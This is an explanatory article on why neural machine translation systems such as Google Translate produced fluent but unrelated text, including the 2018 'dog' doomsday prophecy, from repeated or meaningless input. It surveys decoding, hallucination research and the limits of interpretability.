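# Why neural translation systems produce strange text from repetitive or meaningless input

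## How neural translation works and what counts as a hallucination

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations. It displaced phrase-based translation, which cut each sentence into words and short phrases and translated these largely independently. Google began switching to neural translation in September 2016. In *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Le and Schuster (2016) announced that the new system already handled every Chinese-to-English request on Google Translate's web and mobile apps, about 18 million translations a day. They acknowledged that it still made errors no human translator would make, such as dropping words and mistranslating names.

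Neural translators have produced fluent sentences unrelated to the input when given one word repeated many times or a run of meaningless syllables. In the best-known case, Google Translate turned "dog", typed 19 times with the source language set to Maori, into a prophecy of the end times. Such input, which has almost no linguistic content, is called degenerate. It is an extreme case of out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the examples in a model's training data. A medical leaflet is also out-of-distribution for a model trained on film subtitles, but it has a meaning and a correct translation.

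### One sentence through the network

Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, illustrates neural translation with an English-German system that translates "history is a great teacher" as "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer". The system is an encoder-decoder model, a network in which the encoder reads the source and the decoder writes the translation.

Before the encoder can start, the text must be split into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe a fixed set of 8,000 to 32,000 "wordpieces". Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". The procedure can segment any string of characters, so it processes a line of random letters just as it does a sentence.

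The encoder then computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the design of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, each vector carries information about the whole sentence, with most of it about the neighbourhood of its own word. Earlier encoder-decoder models had squeezed the entire source into a single vector of fixed length, and their quality fell off sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues kept all the vectors and added attention, an operation that takes a weighted average of them afresh for every word of the translation. With source vectors h₁ to hₙ, the average is

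c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1.

A small network inside the model gives each source position i a score eᵢ for its relevance to the next word, and the weight on that position is αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)). When the model is about to write the German "ist", most of the weight falls on the English "is", and c is close to the vector for that one word. The weight can also spread over several words. In translating "the man" into French, the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun, and the model of Bahdanau and colleagues put weight on both English words when it wrote the "l'" of "l'homme".

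Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Attention therefore always returns a weighted average of the source vectors, even when none of those vectors is relevant.

From this average and from the words already written, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole translation y, given a source x, is the product of these steps:

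p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

In the example, this is the probability of "die" given the English sentence, times the probability of "Geschichte" given the English sentence and "die", and so on until a special symbol marks the end. Each factor depends on both the source and the part of the translation already produced. A model trained on enough German can produce grammatical continuations of "die Geschichte ist ein" from those words alone, whatever the English sentence was.

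### Choosing the words

The formula scores a translation but does not find one, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the translation at each step and cannot revise earlier choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that token A has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and token B 0.4, but the best next word has a probability of only 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a two-word sequence of probability 0.15, though one of 0.36 was available. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations, extending all of them at each step and retaining the best few. Beam search with two candidates would have found the better sequence here.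 Google's 2016 system typically kept 8 to 12 candidates, and Wu and colleagues found that keeping 4 or even 2 reduced quality only slightly.

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable translation. According to Stahlberg, more exhaustive search often makes neural translations worse, because the most probable output is not always the best translation. A bad translation is therefore not necessarily caused by a search error.

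### Why there is always an answer

Neither procedure checks whether the winning candidate is any good. Some token has the highest probability at every step, however low that probability is. If the distribution over 32,000 tokens is nearly flat, the top token's probability may be well below one per cent, and greedy decoding outputs it just as it would a token at 99 per cent. That token then becomes part of the context for predicting the next one.

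Google's refinements of beam search also only compared candidates with each other. One adjusted scores for length, because each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, which would otherwise favor short translations. Another discarded candidates that scored too far below the best one. A third, the coverage penalty, lowered a translation's score if some source words had received little attention. Wu and colleagues added it because neural systems sometimes left parts of a sentence untranslated. But the penalty uses only attention weights and doesn't measure meaning, so a sentence unrelated to the source can avoid it if the weights happen to be spread across the source words.

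Training does not teach the network to withhold a translation either. The standard method adjusts the network to maximise the sum of log p(y* | x) over all training pairs, where y* is the translation supplied with source x. Every source has a translation to imitate, and the objective has no term for declining to give one. Google's team also tried a second stage of training that rewarded overlap with the supplied translation, but this gave no credit for withholding an answer. Wu and colleagues also note that ordinary training never exposes the model to incorrect outputs, so it does not learn to recover from its own errors. In use, each error feeds into the next prediction. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) attributes hallucinations on text from unfamiliar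 domains partly to this bias.

In a comment on *Electric sheep*, an April 2017 post on Language Log, a blog run by linguists, a reader argued that if Google Translate could report how likely its answer to repeated syllables was to be correct, it would give a very low figure. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, replied that "probability" was not really an applicable concept for such networks. That goes too far for Google's system, since Wu and colleagues define p(y | x) explicitly and their search ranks candidates by it. But Liberman was partly right, because p(y | x) is the share of probability that one string receives among all possible strings, not the chance that the string is a correct translation. An ordinary sentence with a hundred acceptable translations will have a low probability for each.

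Dividing by length makes the figure somewhat easier to compare across sentences. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, take the average log-probability per token,

(1/L) × Σₖ log p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x),

with L the number of tokens in the output, as a measure of the model's confidence, and use it to flag suspect translations. An operator could withhold any translation below some threshold. Liberman proposed a guard at the other end, a front end trained to recognise sufficiently unlikely input before it reaches the translator. Both are additions to the standard pipeline.

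### Three kinds of network

The formula for p(y | x) does not specify the type of network that computes it. Google's 2016 system used long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, eight in the encoder and eight in the decoder. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries a running state from each to the next, so the state after twenty repetitions of a word can differ from the state after nineteen. The bottom layer of Google's encoder processed the sentence in both directions, and the other seven processed it in one. The system used attention only to connect the decoder to the encoder.

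The transformer, introduced in 2017, drops the running state and uses attention in three places. In the encoder, attention mixes information among the source tokens; between the encoder and decoder, it works as before; and in the decoder, it draws on the translation so far. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the transformer adds to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that encodes its position. Twenty copies of "dog" therefore enter the transformer identical except for those position numbers. A transformer also runs several attention operations in parallel, usually eight, and Stahlberg notes that it is no longer obvious how to extract a single table of weights linking source words to translated words. This complicates attempts to explain a failure from the attention weights.

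Both designs keep source and translation in separate parts of the network. A decoder-only language model, the type behind most chat assistants, has no encoder. It produces the translation by continuing a text that contains the instruction followed by the source. The formula still holds, with x now the earlier part of the text, but the same attention operation covers both source and translation. A large share of the attention weight can go to a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink.

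Dedicated translation systems and chat models differ in training as well as architecture. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) compared M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder transformers trained on 7.5 billion paired sentences in 100 languages, with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Language models like ChatGPT learn mostly from text in one language at a time rather than from paired translations, and ChatGPT was also trained on human feedback. It failed in different ways from M2M-100, producing output in the wrong language, continuing past the end of the translation, or failing to translate at all. The argument that nothing in training teaches a system to decline fits dedicated translation systems like M2M-100, but it needs qualification for chat models because training on human feedback can reward them for saying that a task is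 impossible.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

In translation, a hallucination is an output whose content is detached from the source text. This usage goes back to *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Later authors cite the paper under Katherine Lee's name. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) then sorted hallucinations into the types that most later work uses.

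They first divide hallucinations by how they arise. A hallucination under perturbation appears after a small change, such as an extra word at the front, to a source that the model had translated adequately. A natural hallucination occurs on an unaltered source. The test for the first kind uses an adjusted form of BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, that runs from 0 to 1. The original translation must score above 0.09 against a human reference, and the translation of the altered source must score below 0.01 against the original translation. This test detects a collapse in the output without comparing it to the source, so, as Guerreiro and colleagues observed in 2023, it does not directly measure detachment from the source.

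Natural hallucinations fall into two further types, based on what the output looks like. A detached hallucination is fluent but has nothing to do with the source. In an example from Raunak and colleagues, a German sentence means "this can only be detected if controls undertaken are more rigorous", but the model's English began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and went on to call it a privilege to fight. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate output that repeats the same words or phrases in a loop. Their example starts from a German sentence reporting that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The output left out the pizzas and said that "the us" "has been in the past two decades", then "has been in the same position as the us", and finally "has been in the united states". Both outputs came from a group of small transformers, most of which the team had trained on data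 that included deliberately mismatched sentence pairs, so they illustrate the two types but don't show how common they are in commercial products.

Papers define hallucination differently, so they can report different rates for the same set of translations. Agarwal and colleagues also counted translations that broke off early and outputs that merely copied the source, while Raunak and colleagues treated both as separate faults. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins likewise exclude incomplete translations. They also exclude wrong names and dates, because a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. But their definition is broader in another respect. Earlier work had assumed that a fluent hallucination bears no relation to its source, but they found many that are partly related to it. For a complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, one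 model produced a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm near the train station. They call such outputs "strongly detached" and those with no relation to the source "fully detached".

All of these definitions are hard to apply to degenerate input because they assume the source has a meaning to be faithful to. A faithful translation of "dog" typed 19 times is itself repetitive. The automatic check for oscillation that Raunak and colleagues use allows for this by flagging an output only if its most frequent four-word sequence appears at least two more times than the source's most frequent one. For a string of random letters, a copy is arguably the most sensible output, and Google's engineers built their wordpiece vocabulary to make copying easy, since names and numbers often need it. Yet under the 2018 criteria, a copied source could count as a hallucination. The prophecy is easier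 to classify, since a fluent passage about the end times is detached from the repeated word "dog" by any definition.

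## What users saw when they fed translators repeated words

Mark Liberman began collecting similar outputs from Google Translate fifteen months before the "dog" prophecy reached the news. His first batch appeared on 15 April 2017 in Language Log's *What a tangled web they weave*, which lists the English translations of short strings of Japanese and Korean characters as he repeated them more and more times. One Japanese string, the tail end of the words for both "juice" and "news", became "Juice", then "News", then "Auspicious". Next came long runs of a single letter and some transliterated syllables ("Susui Suu Suu"), and by the twelfth line the output was fluent English: "It is a good thing to see and do." The translations of a second string also changed from a word to babble and then to sentences.

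A Korean string mostly produced loops, with "Public mind is public mind" repeating for whole lines. This is the pattern of an oscillatory hallucination, although here the source was repetitive too. Complete sentences appeared between the loops, including one about the government not being responsible for the actions of the public.

### Counting the repetitions

In his next Language Log post, *A long short-term memory of Gertrude Stein*, Liberman fed the translator repeated copies of a meaningless pair of Thai characters. One or two copies gave "What", 10 to 17 gave "This is how it is", and 18 to 24 gave "This is how it is supposed to be". At 25 copies the output changed to "This is how it is made to be", and at 26 it changed again. Beyond that, the sentences grew longer and became ungrammatical.

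Readers tried other scripts. In the comments on the first post, one repeated the Cyrillic syllable "жо" and got "Reverently" and "Rejoicing", then "There are many people who can help you". Another continued the series and got sentences about burning oil. Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a long unbroken string can look like an ordinary sentence. A reader suggested on Language Log that this might contribute to the failure, but added that the Cyrillic series seemed to count against the idea, since Russian puts spaces between words.

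Latin letters also produced strange text. In the comments on Language Log's *More Deep Translation arcana* (2017), a reader entered long rows of "îñ" as French and got "Committee on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Terrorism", a garbled version of the name of a United Nations women's rights body.

Input without repetition also produced strange text. In Language Log's *The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere* (2017), a reader drummed his fingers on a keyboard set to Thai and got a translation that began "There are six sparks in the sky, each with six spheres". Another reader deleted the tone mark at the start of the input and got "The six of them are so", with the last letter repeated about a hundred times.

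Most of the striking outputs were in English. A reader who asked for German, French and Finnish mostly got the source characters back, and Liberman thought this was probably because Google had many times more training material for English. Strange outputs did appear in other languages, though. A commenter on Language Log's *Easy going crazy* (2018) entered "ing" about thirty times as English, asked for Chinese, and got a patent-style sentence about an invention that supplies an effective accelerant.

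Google may have tried to stop this early on. On 8 May 2017, Liberman added a note to Language Log's *Your gigantic crocodile!* (2017) saying that someone at the company had noticed and had "(probably)" introduced simple protections. He inferred this from the outputs, because many of the tricks had become boring. Any filter Google added was incomplete, since by October Language Log's *You need to know something* (2017) was reporting new sentences from repeated Japanese characters.

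A commenter on the February 2018 post found the sharpest threshold by repeating the Japanese character "fu". Google Translate rendered up to 20 copies as laughter, "hehehuhuhuhu", which is a reasonable translation. It translated 21 copies as "It's a 5-minute walk from the center of Hua Hin." This comes close to a hallucination under perturbation, because adding one character was enough to cause the change.

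In November 2018 Liberman checked whether the behaviour persisted. In the Language Log post *Today's Google Translate poetry* (2018), he chose five random characters of hiragana, a Japanese syllabic script, and listed the results for one to nine copies and for thirteen.

| Copies of the five characters | English output |
|---|---|
| 1 | Oh yeah |
| 2 | I am afraid that |
| 3 | We have an Omote |
| 4 | We will hold an Om to Oh no |
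| 5 | We will send out a certain number of employees |
| 6 | We will send out a certain number of employees to a certain number of employees |
| 7 | We will hold a certain number of employees and one million yen |
| 8 | We do not want to be an omen |
| 9 | We will transfer a certain amount of money to a certain number of employees |
| 13 | We did not wish to be a member of the company. Ah |

The wording changes at every step, with no plateau like the one in the Thai example. The subject matter is steadier, and from five copies on, most of the lines sound like company correspondence. A commenter put the same characters through Microsoft's Bing translator, which also used a neural system, and found its outputs "a lot tamer". They were mostly variations on "There was a" and "I was there", trailing off into dots.

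### Changing only the declared language

Another commenter on the November post came closer to a controlled comparison by entering the same text, "A ae aei aeio aeiou" repeated seven times, and changing only the source language in Google Translate. With the source set to Georgian or Malayalam, the output was a passage that opens "And it came to pass, that he sent to the king of Israel". Portuguese produced a clause from a legal regulation, with a date of entry into force. Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi produced an offer to help with any questions. Hawaiian, Igbo, Maori, Samoan and Yoruba all produced the same run of "yes, yes, yes" followed by "let me go".

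The input was identical each time, so some of the difference between scripture and regulation must come from how Google's system handled each language setting. The groupings are odd because Samoan and Yoruba are unrelated. One network may have served several languages, but the outputs alone are not enough to confirm that.

### "Dog" and "ag" in July 2018

The prophecy circulated on Reddit before journalists reported it. According to Fortune (2018), members of a forum for odd Google Translate results had noticed the pattern in the preceding weeks. On 18 July, the Skeptophilia blog post *Doomsday translation* (2018) relayed a report that typing "dog" 20 times and translating it from Hawaiian produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock and the return of Jesus.

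Two days later, Jon Christian's article for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, made the story widely known. His example used the word "dog" repeated 19 times, with Maori as the source language. The output began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and ended with "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return".

Other outlets reported different counts. The Independent printed the same text for 18 copies translated from Maori. *Google Translate is fucking up and sending out doomsday messages* (Navlakha, 2018) gave a shorter version for 16 copies, which stops at "dramatic developments in the world" and leaves out the end times. At some counts, a reader in the discussion thread for Boing Boing's *Google Translate's deep dream* (2018) got mostly copied text, except that one row of "dog" had the word "christian" in the middle.

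Christian's second case was "ag", repeated and translated from Somali. The results included the "sons of Gershon", the "name of the LORD", cubits and Deuteronomy. Motherboard matched some of this to the Old Testament, where Exodus 27:18 gives a length of a hundred cubits and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon. The output resembles these verses in subject and vocabulary, but the article does not show that Google Translate reproduced any verse word for word. Fortune's retelling wrongly gave the source language for "ag" as Irish.

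Google's spokesperson, Justin Burr, told Christian that the outputs were "simply a function of inputting nonsense into the system, to which nonsense is generated". That does not explain why the nonsense took the form of a prophecy. Burr declined to answer when Christian asked whether the training material included religious texts.

It is hard to tell from the reports when the output disappeared. Skeptophilia reported that the Hawaiian version had vanished within hours of appearing on Reddit. Christian wrote that, before his article came out, one translation disappeared after Motherboard sent it to Google as an example. Yet on 21 July The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* still described the Maori version as working. These accounts are consistent with Google removing examples one at a time or applying a partial filter, and it could have done either without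 finding the cause.

### The explanations people offered

Alexander Rush, then an assistant professor at Harvard working on machine translation, traced the outputs to Google's switch to neural translation. He told Motherboard that nearly all the text such a model learns from looks like human language, so training pushes it to produce "something, at all costs, that also looks like human language". Given an input very unlike its examples, the model will write fluent text unrelated to it. This fits the standard training objective, which never rewards a refusal. Rush's account explains the fluent outputs better than the others, since the transliterated syllables and the row of copied dogs do not look like human language. It also does not explain why one more repetition would turn babble into a sentence.

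Sean Colbath, a senior scientist at BBN Technologies speaking only for himself, suggested an explanation for the religious content. Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have far less translated text than English or Chinese, so Google might have relied on the Bible, which exists in a great many languages, to train its models for them. Given nonsense, a model might then guess by reproducing part of its training text. Rush agreed that biblical training data could explain some of the outputs.

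The vowel experiment of November 2018 gives this idea some support, since the genre of the output changed with the declared language. The French committee text and the Chinese patent text also give it some support, because they resemble documents that organisations routinely publish in several languages. But the Japanese series shows that the failure can occur without a shortage of translated text, so scarcity could at most explain why the output was religious. The prophecy is not scripture, because it mentions the Doomsday Clock, a modern symbol of nuclear danger. If Google Translate copied the passage from its training data, the source was something like a sermon or a religious website. Testing Colbath's idea would require changing the training data and seeing how the output changes, which users of a public service cannot do.

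Liberman wrote on Language Log that a neural translation system maps inputs to outputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. If the system is recursive, meaning that it feeds its results back into itself, he thought it likely to show the "instability characteristic of non-linear recursive systems". Small differences in the input can then grow with each step. He also pointed to experiments by Andrej Karpathy, who had trained LSTM networks on Shakespeare or Wikipedia and let them generate new text in the same style. Those networks had no source sentence to translate, so a network can produce fluent text that resembles its training material without meaningful input.

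Instability fits the sudden changes, such as the switch from laughter at 20 copies of "fu" to a hotel-style description at 21, but it does not fully explain the seven identical Thai sentences. Each added copy can shift the probabilities behind a sentence without changing the output, until a different sentence becomes more probable. A jump in the output may therefore reflect a small, smooth change inside the network. The printed outputs cannot show how a recurrent network's state evolves under a repeated input, which is a question for theory.

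The linguist Geoff Pullum, whom Liberman quoted in the same post, compared Google Translate to a tag system, a very simple rewriting procedure that the mathematician Emil Post studied in 1921. Post's example works on strings of 0s and 1s. If the string starts with 0, the procedure deletes the first three symbols and adds 00 to the end. If it starts with 1, the procedure deletes the first three and adds 1101. It then repeats these steps on the new string, so 10010 becomes 101101 and then 1011101. Some strings eventually shrink until the process stops, while others cycle for ever.

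Pullum had written a short script for a version of the tag system that uses the letters a and b, and its behaviour changed erratically with the length of the input. With up to 13 b's it seemed to loop for ever. It stopped after 410 steps with 14, after 409 with 15 and after 408 with 16, but with 17 it seemed to loop again. He suspected that Google Translate's response to repeated syllables was "recursively unsolvable", meaning that no general procedure could predict it. The comparison shows that a fixed rule with no randomness can behave very differently when the input has one extra symbol. It explains translation less well, because the hard question about a tag system is whether it ever stops, and Google Translate returned an answer for every input in these reports. Running it was therefore enough to find out what it would do.

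Another theory, from users of the Reddit forum, was that the sentences came from private emails or messages. Burr denied this, saying that the system learns from translations on the web and has no access to private messages. The recognisable outputs also resembled public texts, such as hotel descriptions and official documents, though that does not rule out private sources.

Motherboard suggested that disgruntled employees might be responsible, or mischievous users abusing the button for suggesting better translations. Skeptophilia thought bored programmers were the more likely cause, and took the quick disappearance of the strange output as a sign that a supervisor had intervened. Rush thought Google's internal quality filters would probably catch manipulation through the suggestion button. The Language Log series makes a prank even less likely. A prankster would have had to plant sentences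 for dozens of meaningless strings in several scripts, with different text at different repetition counts, more than a year before anyone entered "dog" as Maori text.

### Public translators in 2025 and 2026

Google Translate now has a Classic mode, which only translates, and an Advanced mode, which runs on Google's large language model Gemini, according to 24tv.ua's *Новая форма переводчика*. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported in February that users had found the Advanced mode sometimes replies to a text instead of translating it.

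*Translategate* (Alex, 5 October 2025) is the closest thing to a recent test of nonsense input. Alex followed up rumours from 2023 that Instagram's translate button turned comments such as "Oouga Bouga" into racist or sexual remarks, and found similar behaviour in Google Translate when the source language was Somali. He reported that it still occurred, and included a Bulgarian example from 2025. He doubted another user's theory that malicious suggestions had poisoned the system, because their effect would have had to last from 2018 to 2025.

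These were short nonsense phrases, which is a different test from typing one word 19 times. Nobody appears to have published a dated test of long repetition on the Gemini-based mode or on rival translators built on language models. The 2017 and 2018 outputs came from dedicated translation systems, so they are a poor guide to the results of such a test.

### How far the reports can be trusted

The failure was real, since several outlets reported the same prophecy at similar numbers of repetitions, and Liberman and his readers produced comparable results over a year and a half. They often changed only the number of repetitions or only the declared language, and their results show that the output depended on both.

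These reports don't show how often repeated words produced strange translations, because people posted what amused them and often removed duplicates. One reader who repeated a single Thai character reported nothing interesting, and another had never found a good example between English and Spanish, but nobody counted such attempts. Even a full count would cover only strings that people chose in the hope of breaking the system, so we could infer little from it about ordinary text.

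Readers cannot determine the cause from the reports either. Google could alter the service between tests, and outsiders had neither its training data nor its network's weights. The prophecy fits the explanations from Rush, Colbath and Liberman equally well. A decoder trained to write fluent English, a religious web page in the training data and a network highly sensitive to one more "dog" could all have contributed.

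## Why these outputs are hard to explain

Explaining why Google Translate turned the word "dog", repeated 19 times, into a prophecy involves three separate questions. The first is why the output was unrelated to the source, when the system could have copied "dog" or repeated some translation of it. The second is why the text was about the Doomsday Clock, since unrelated output can also describe a hotel or a company's employees. The third is which computation inside the network produced those words. An answer to one question may not answer the others. If Google had trained its Maori system mostly on sermons, that would explain the religious subject, but not why the system produced a prophecy instead of copying "dog".

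Google told Motherboard that nonsense input produces nonsense output. This addresses only why the translation loses its connection to the source text, and it explains that incompletely, because meaningless input does not always cause the failure. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Electric sheep* reported that the French word "plume", repeated with spaces, came out as "feather" repeated. Without the spaces, "plumeplumeplumeplume" became "Zones Zones allowed me Zones filoplumes".

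Meaningful input can also produce strange text. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) ran a German-English transformer on European Union legislation. It translated an all-capitals sentence about everyone's right to choose a profession as "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM" and some garbled phrases about standards and employment.

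Even a complete account of the computation would describe only one trained network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between explaining why a model gave a certain output on a certain input and explaining why it developed that behaviour in training. They consider the first kind of explanation useful but scientifically limited, because it applies to a single set of weights. In 2018, Alexander Rush and Sean Colbath both gave explanations based on training. Rush addressed why the output was unrelated to the source text and Colbath addressed why it was religious, but neither identified the computation that produced it.

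### What outsiders could not see

Google published the design of its 2016 system but not the trained weights. Without them, nobody outside the company could read the probabilities behind an output or switch off part of the network to see what changed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes this as a general obstacle, since most methods for explaining networks need direct access to weights and internal activity.

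Users also had no record of which version of the service had produced a given output. Mark Liberman saved one reader's exact string of Thai characters, with a screenshot of the result, to preserve it "past the next GT update". This record is good evidence that the output occurred, but it does not let anyone run the same network again.

Google would not say whether its training data included religious texts. Confirmation would have made Colbath's idea more plausible, but it would not have shown that those texts produced the prophecy. Tracing an output to particular training examples is harder than finding a likely source among them. Biderman and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed. A researcher can estimate an example's average effect across models retrained on reshuffled data, or its effect on one particular model given the order of that model's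 training data. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so an outsider studying Google's network would need to know the order of the texts as well as their contents.

Researchers can avoid these problems by training their own translation models, but then they are studying a different network. Biderman and colleagues cite work that found the same broad mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training, although the neurons involved varied considerably. They also warn that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data. Researchers can therefore use their own model to support a claim about how translators of its kind fail, but not to identify what happened inside Google's network in July 2018.

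### When one more repetition changes everything

Small changes in the input sometimes replaced the whole output. This can happen without any large change in the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 19 copies of a word, a model's two most probable first tokens are "This" at 0.31 and "It" at 0.30. The most probable next token is "is" after "This" and "was" after "It", each with probability 0.9. If a twentieth copy lowers "This" to 0.30 and raises "It" to 0.31 without changing the other probabilities, a model that always picks the most probable token will switch from "This is" to "It was".

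| | 19 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| First token "This" | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| First token "It" | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "This is" | 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.279 | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.270 |
| "It was" | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.279 |
| Greedy output | "This is …" | "It was …" |

Greedy decoding now starts with "It", and every later token depends on that choice. The two outputs may share no words, even though the model's probabilities have barely changed.

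Beam search makes the jumps harder to locate but does not remove them. If "is" had a probability of 0.8 after "This", the totals at 19 copies would be 0.248 for "This is" and 0.270 for "It was". Beam search would then choose "It was" at both counts, so the change in the most likely first token would not appear in the output. The output would still change abruptly at the count where one complete candidate's total overtook another's.

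The twentieth copy may have changed the sentence only because the score of one possible opening overtook that of another. Even if true, this explains little. It is more important to learn why the two leading candidates were openings unrelated to the source, which the printed text does not show.

The repeated "dog" in this example might have influenced only the first few tokens of the prophecy. Once the decoder has produced "the end times", "Jesus' return" is a likely continuation in English, whatever the source was. The decoder might therefore have generated most of the rest from patterns it had learned from English text. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the source's influence separately at each step.

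### No right answer for comparison

People usually explain why an event happened instead of some alternative. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) calls the alternative the contrast case. In its example, a model reads a letter and predicts that a family will travel "by train". If the contrast case is "on foot", a good explanation is that the writer mentions meeting them at the train station. The same detail would not explain a preference for one train over another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) recommends contrastive explanations for language models and translation in particular, because so many outputs are possible.

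The natural way to study a mistranslation is to compare it with a correct translation. Xu and colleagues did this by taking English sentences that their model translated into Chinese reasonably well, then misspelling words, capitalising their first letters or inserting an extra token at the start. When a few misspellings led the model to translate a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad into Chinese text about the powers of comment moderators, they could compare how the model processed the original and misspelled versions.

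When "dog" is typed 19 times and translated as if it were Maori, there is no correct translation to compare the output with. The alternatives include 19 copies of "dog", a single "dog", an empty box and an error message, and each comparison leads to a different explanation. To explain why the system wrote a prophecy instead of copying its input, one would look for a failure in the copying that usually carries names through a translation. The training objective never rewards a refusal, which is enough to explain why the system didn't return an error message. The Maori training data is the obvious place to look for why it wrote a prophecy rather than a hotel description.

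*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which compares an output with one that did not occur, from "Why P but Q?", which compares outputs that occurred in two different situations. The second question is useful here because it can be asked even when the input has no correct translation. An example is why 20 copies of the Japanese character "fu" produced laughter but 21 produced text about a walk from the centre of Hua Hin. This comparison is useful because laughter was a reasonable translation, so the extra character coincided with the point where the output stopped being related to the input. Comparing the outputs for 18 and 19 copies of "dog" is less useful. If both are unrelated to the input, the comparison can explain why one text replaced another, but not why the system was producing unrelated text at all.

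### Several causes, and several explanations

More than one cause may be enough on its own to produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the input. In their review of earlier work, Xu and colleagues list memorised examples of rare kinds, noise in the training data, training pairs whose two sides differ in meaning, and exposure bias. If two of these are present in one network and either is enough to cause the failure, a researcher who corrects only one will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that it played no part. The researcher cannot detect this mistake from the output text, because both causes can lead to the same sentence.

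Full access to the network does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links input to output. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways, and most of these readings were incompatible with one another. They also searched the network for two candidate procedures for computing XOR and found perfect matches for both.

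The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four. This gives some hope that translation models, which must learn many functions, have fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues say their results may not hold for large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

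Competing explanations also arise when features of the input always occur together. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translator trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine article in Spanish could be responding to the profession or to the gender, and the text contains no sentence that would distinguish the two. Repeated "dog" is similarly ambiguous. The input is long, repetitive and made of an English word labelled as Maori, and a neuron that is active on it might be responding to any of these features. Telling them apart requires other inputs, such as 19 different English words labelled as Maori, or one Maori word repeated 19 times.

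### Few natural examples

Hallucinations on ordinary text are rare, so researchers have to look for likely cases to collect enough to study. Xu and colleagues searched material unlike their models' training data and mostly picked translations with low scores on automatic quality measures. Human annotators then found 111 detached hallucinations among 408 English-Chinese translations and 189 among 423 German-English ones. Because of this selection, the proportions don't measure how often the models hallucinated.

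In a trial on 10,000 sentences of English news, one pair of automatic detectors flagged 9 translations and another flagged 12. At the precision Xu and colleagues report, about 8 and 10 of these, respectively, would be real hallucinations, though the detectors may have missed others. Ten cases divided among four suspected causes would leave two or three for each, too few to tell the causes apart confidently.

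Altering source sentences produces many more hallucinations. Starting with 50,000 sentence pairs, the same team found 2,200 cases in which an altered source led to a hallucination. But a hallucination triggered by a misspelling may not have the same cause as one on clean text, so results from altered sentences need to be checked against natural ones.

Inputs made of repeated words are even easier to generate, but they provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. The seven identical sentences for 18 to 24 copies of the Thai characters are closer to one observation than to seven, because they came from one network processing nearly the same input.

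### Could the system have reported its own doubt?

In the exchange under *Electric sheep*, the commenter expected Google Translate to give its translation of repeated syllables a very low probability of being correct, and Liberman replied that probability hardly applied. He was contrasting the new networks with older translation systems, which estimated probabilities explicitly. He wrote that those estimates were badly wrong but often ranked a right answer above most wrong ones.

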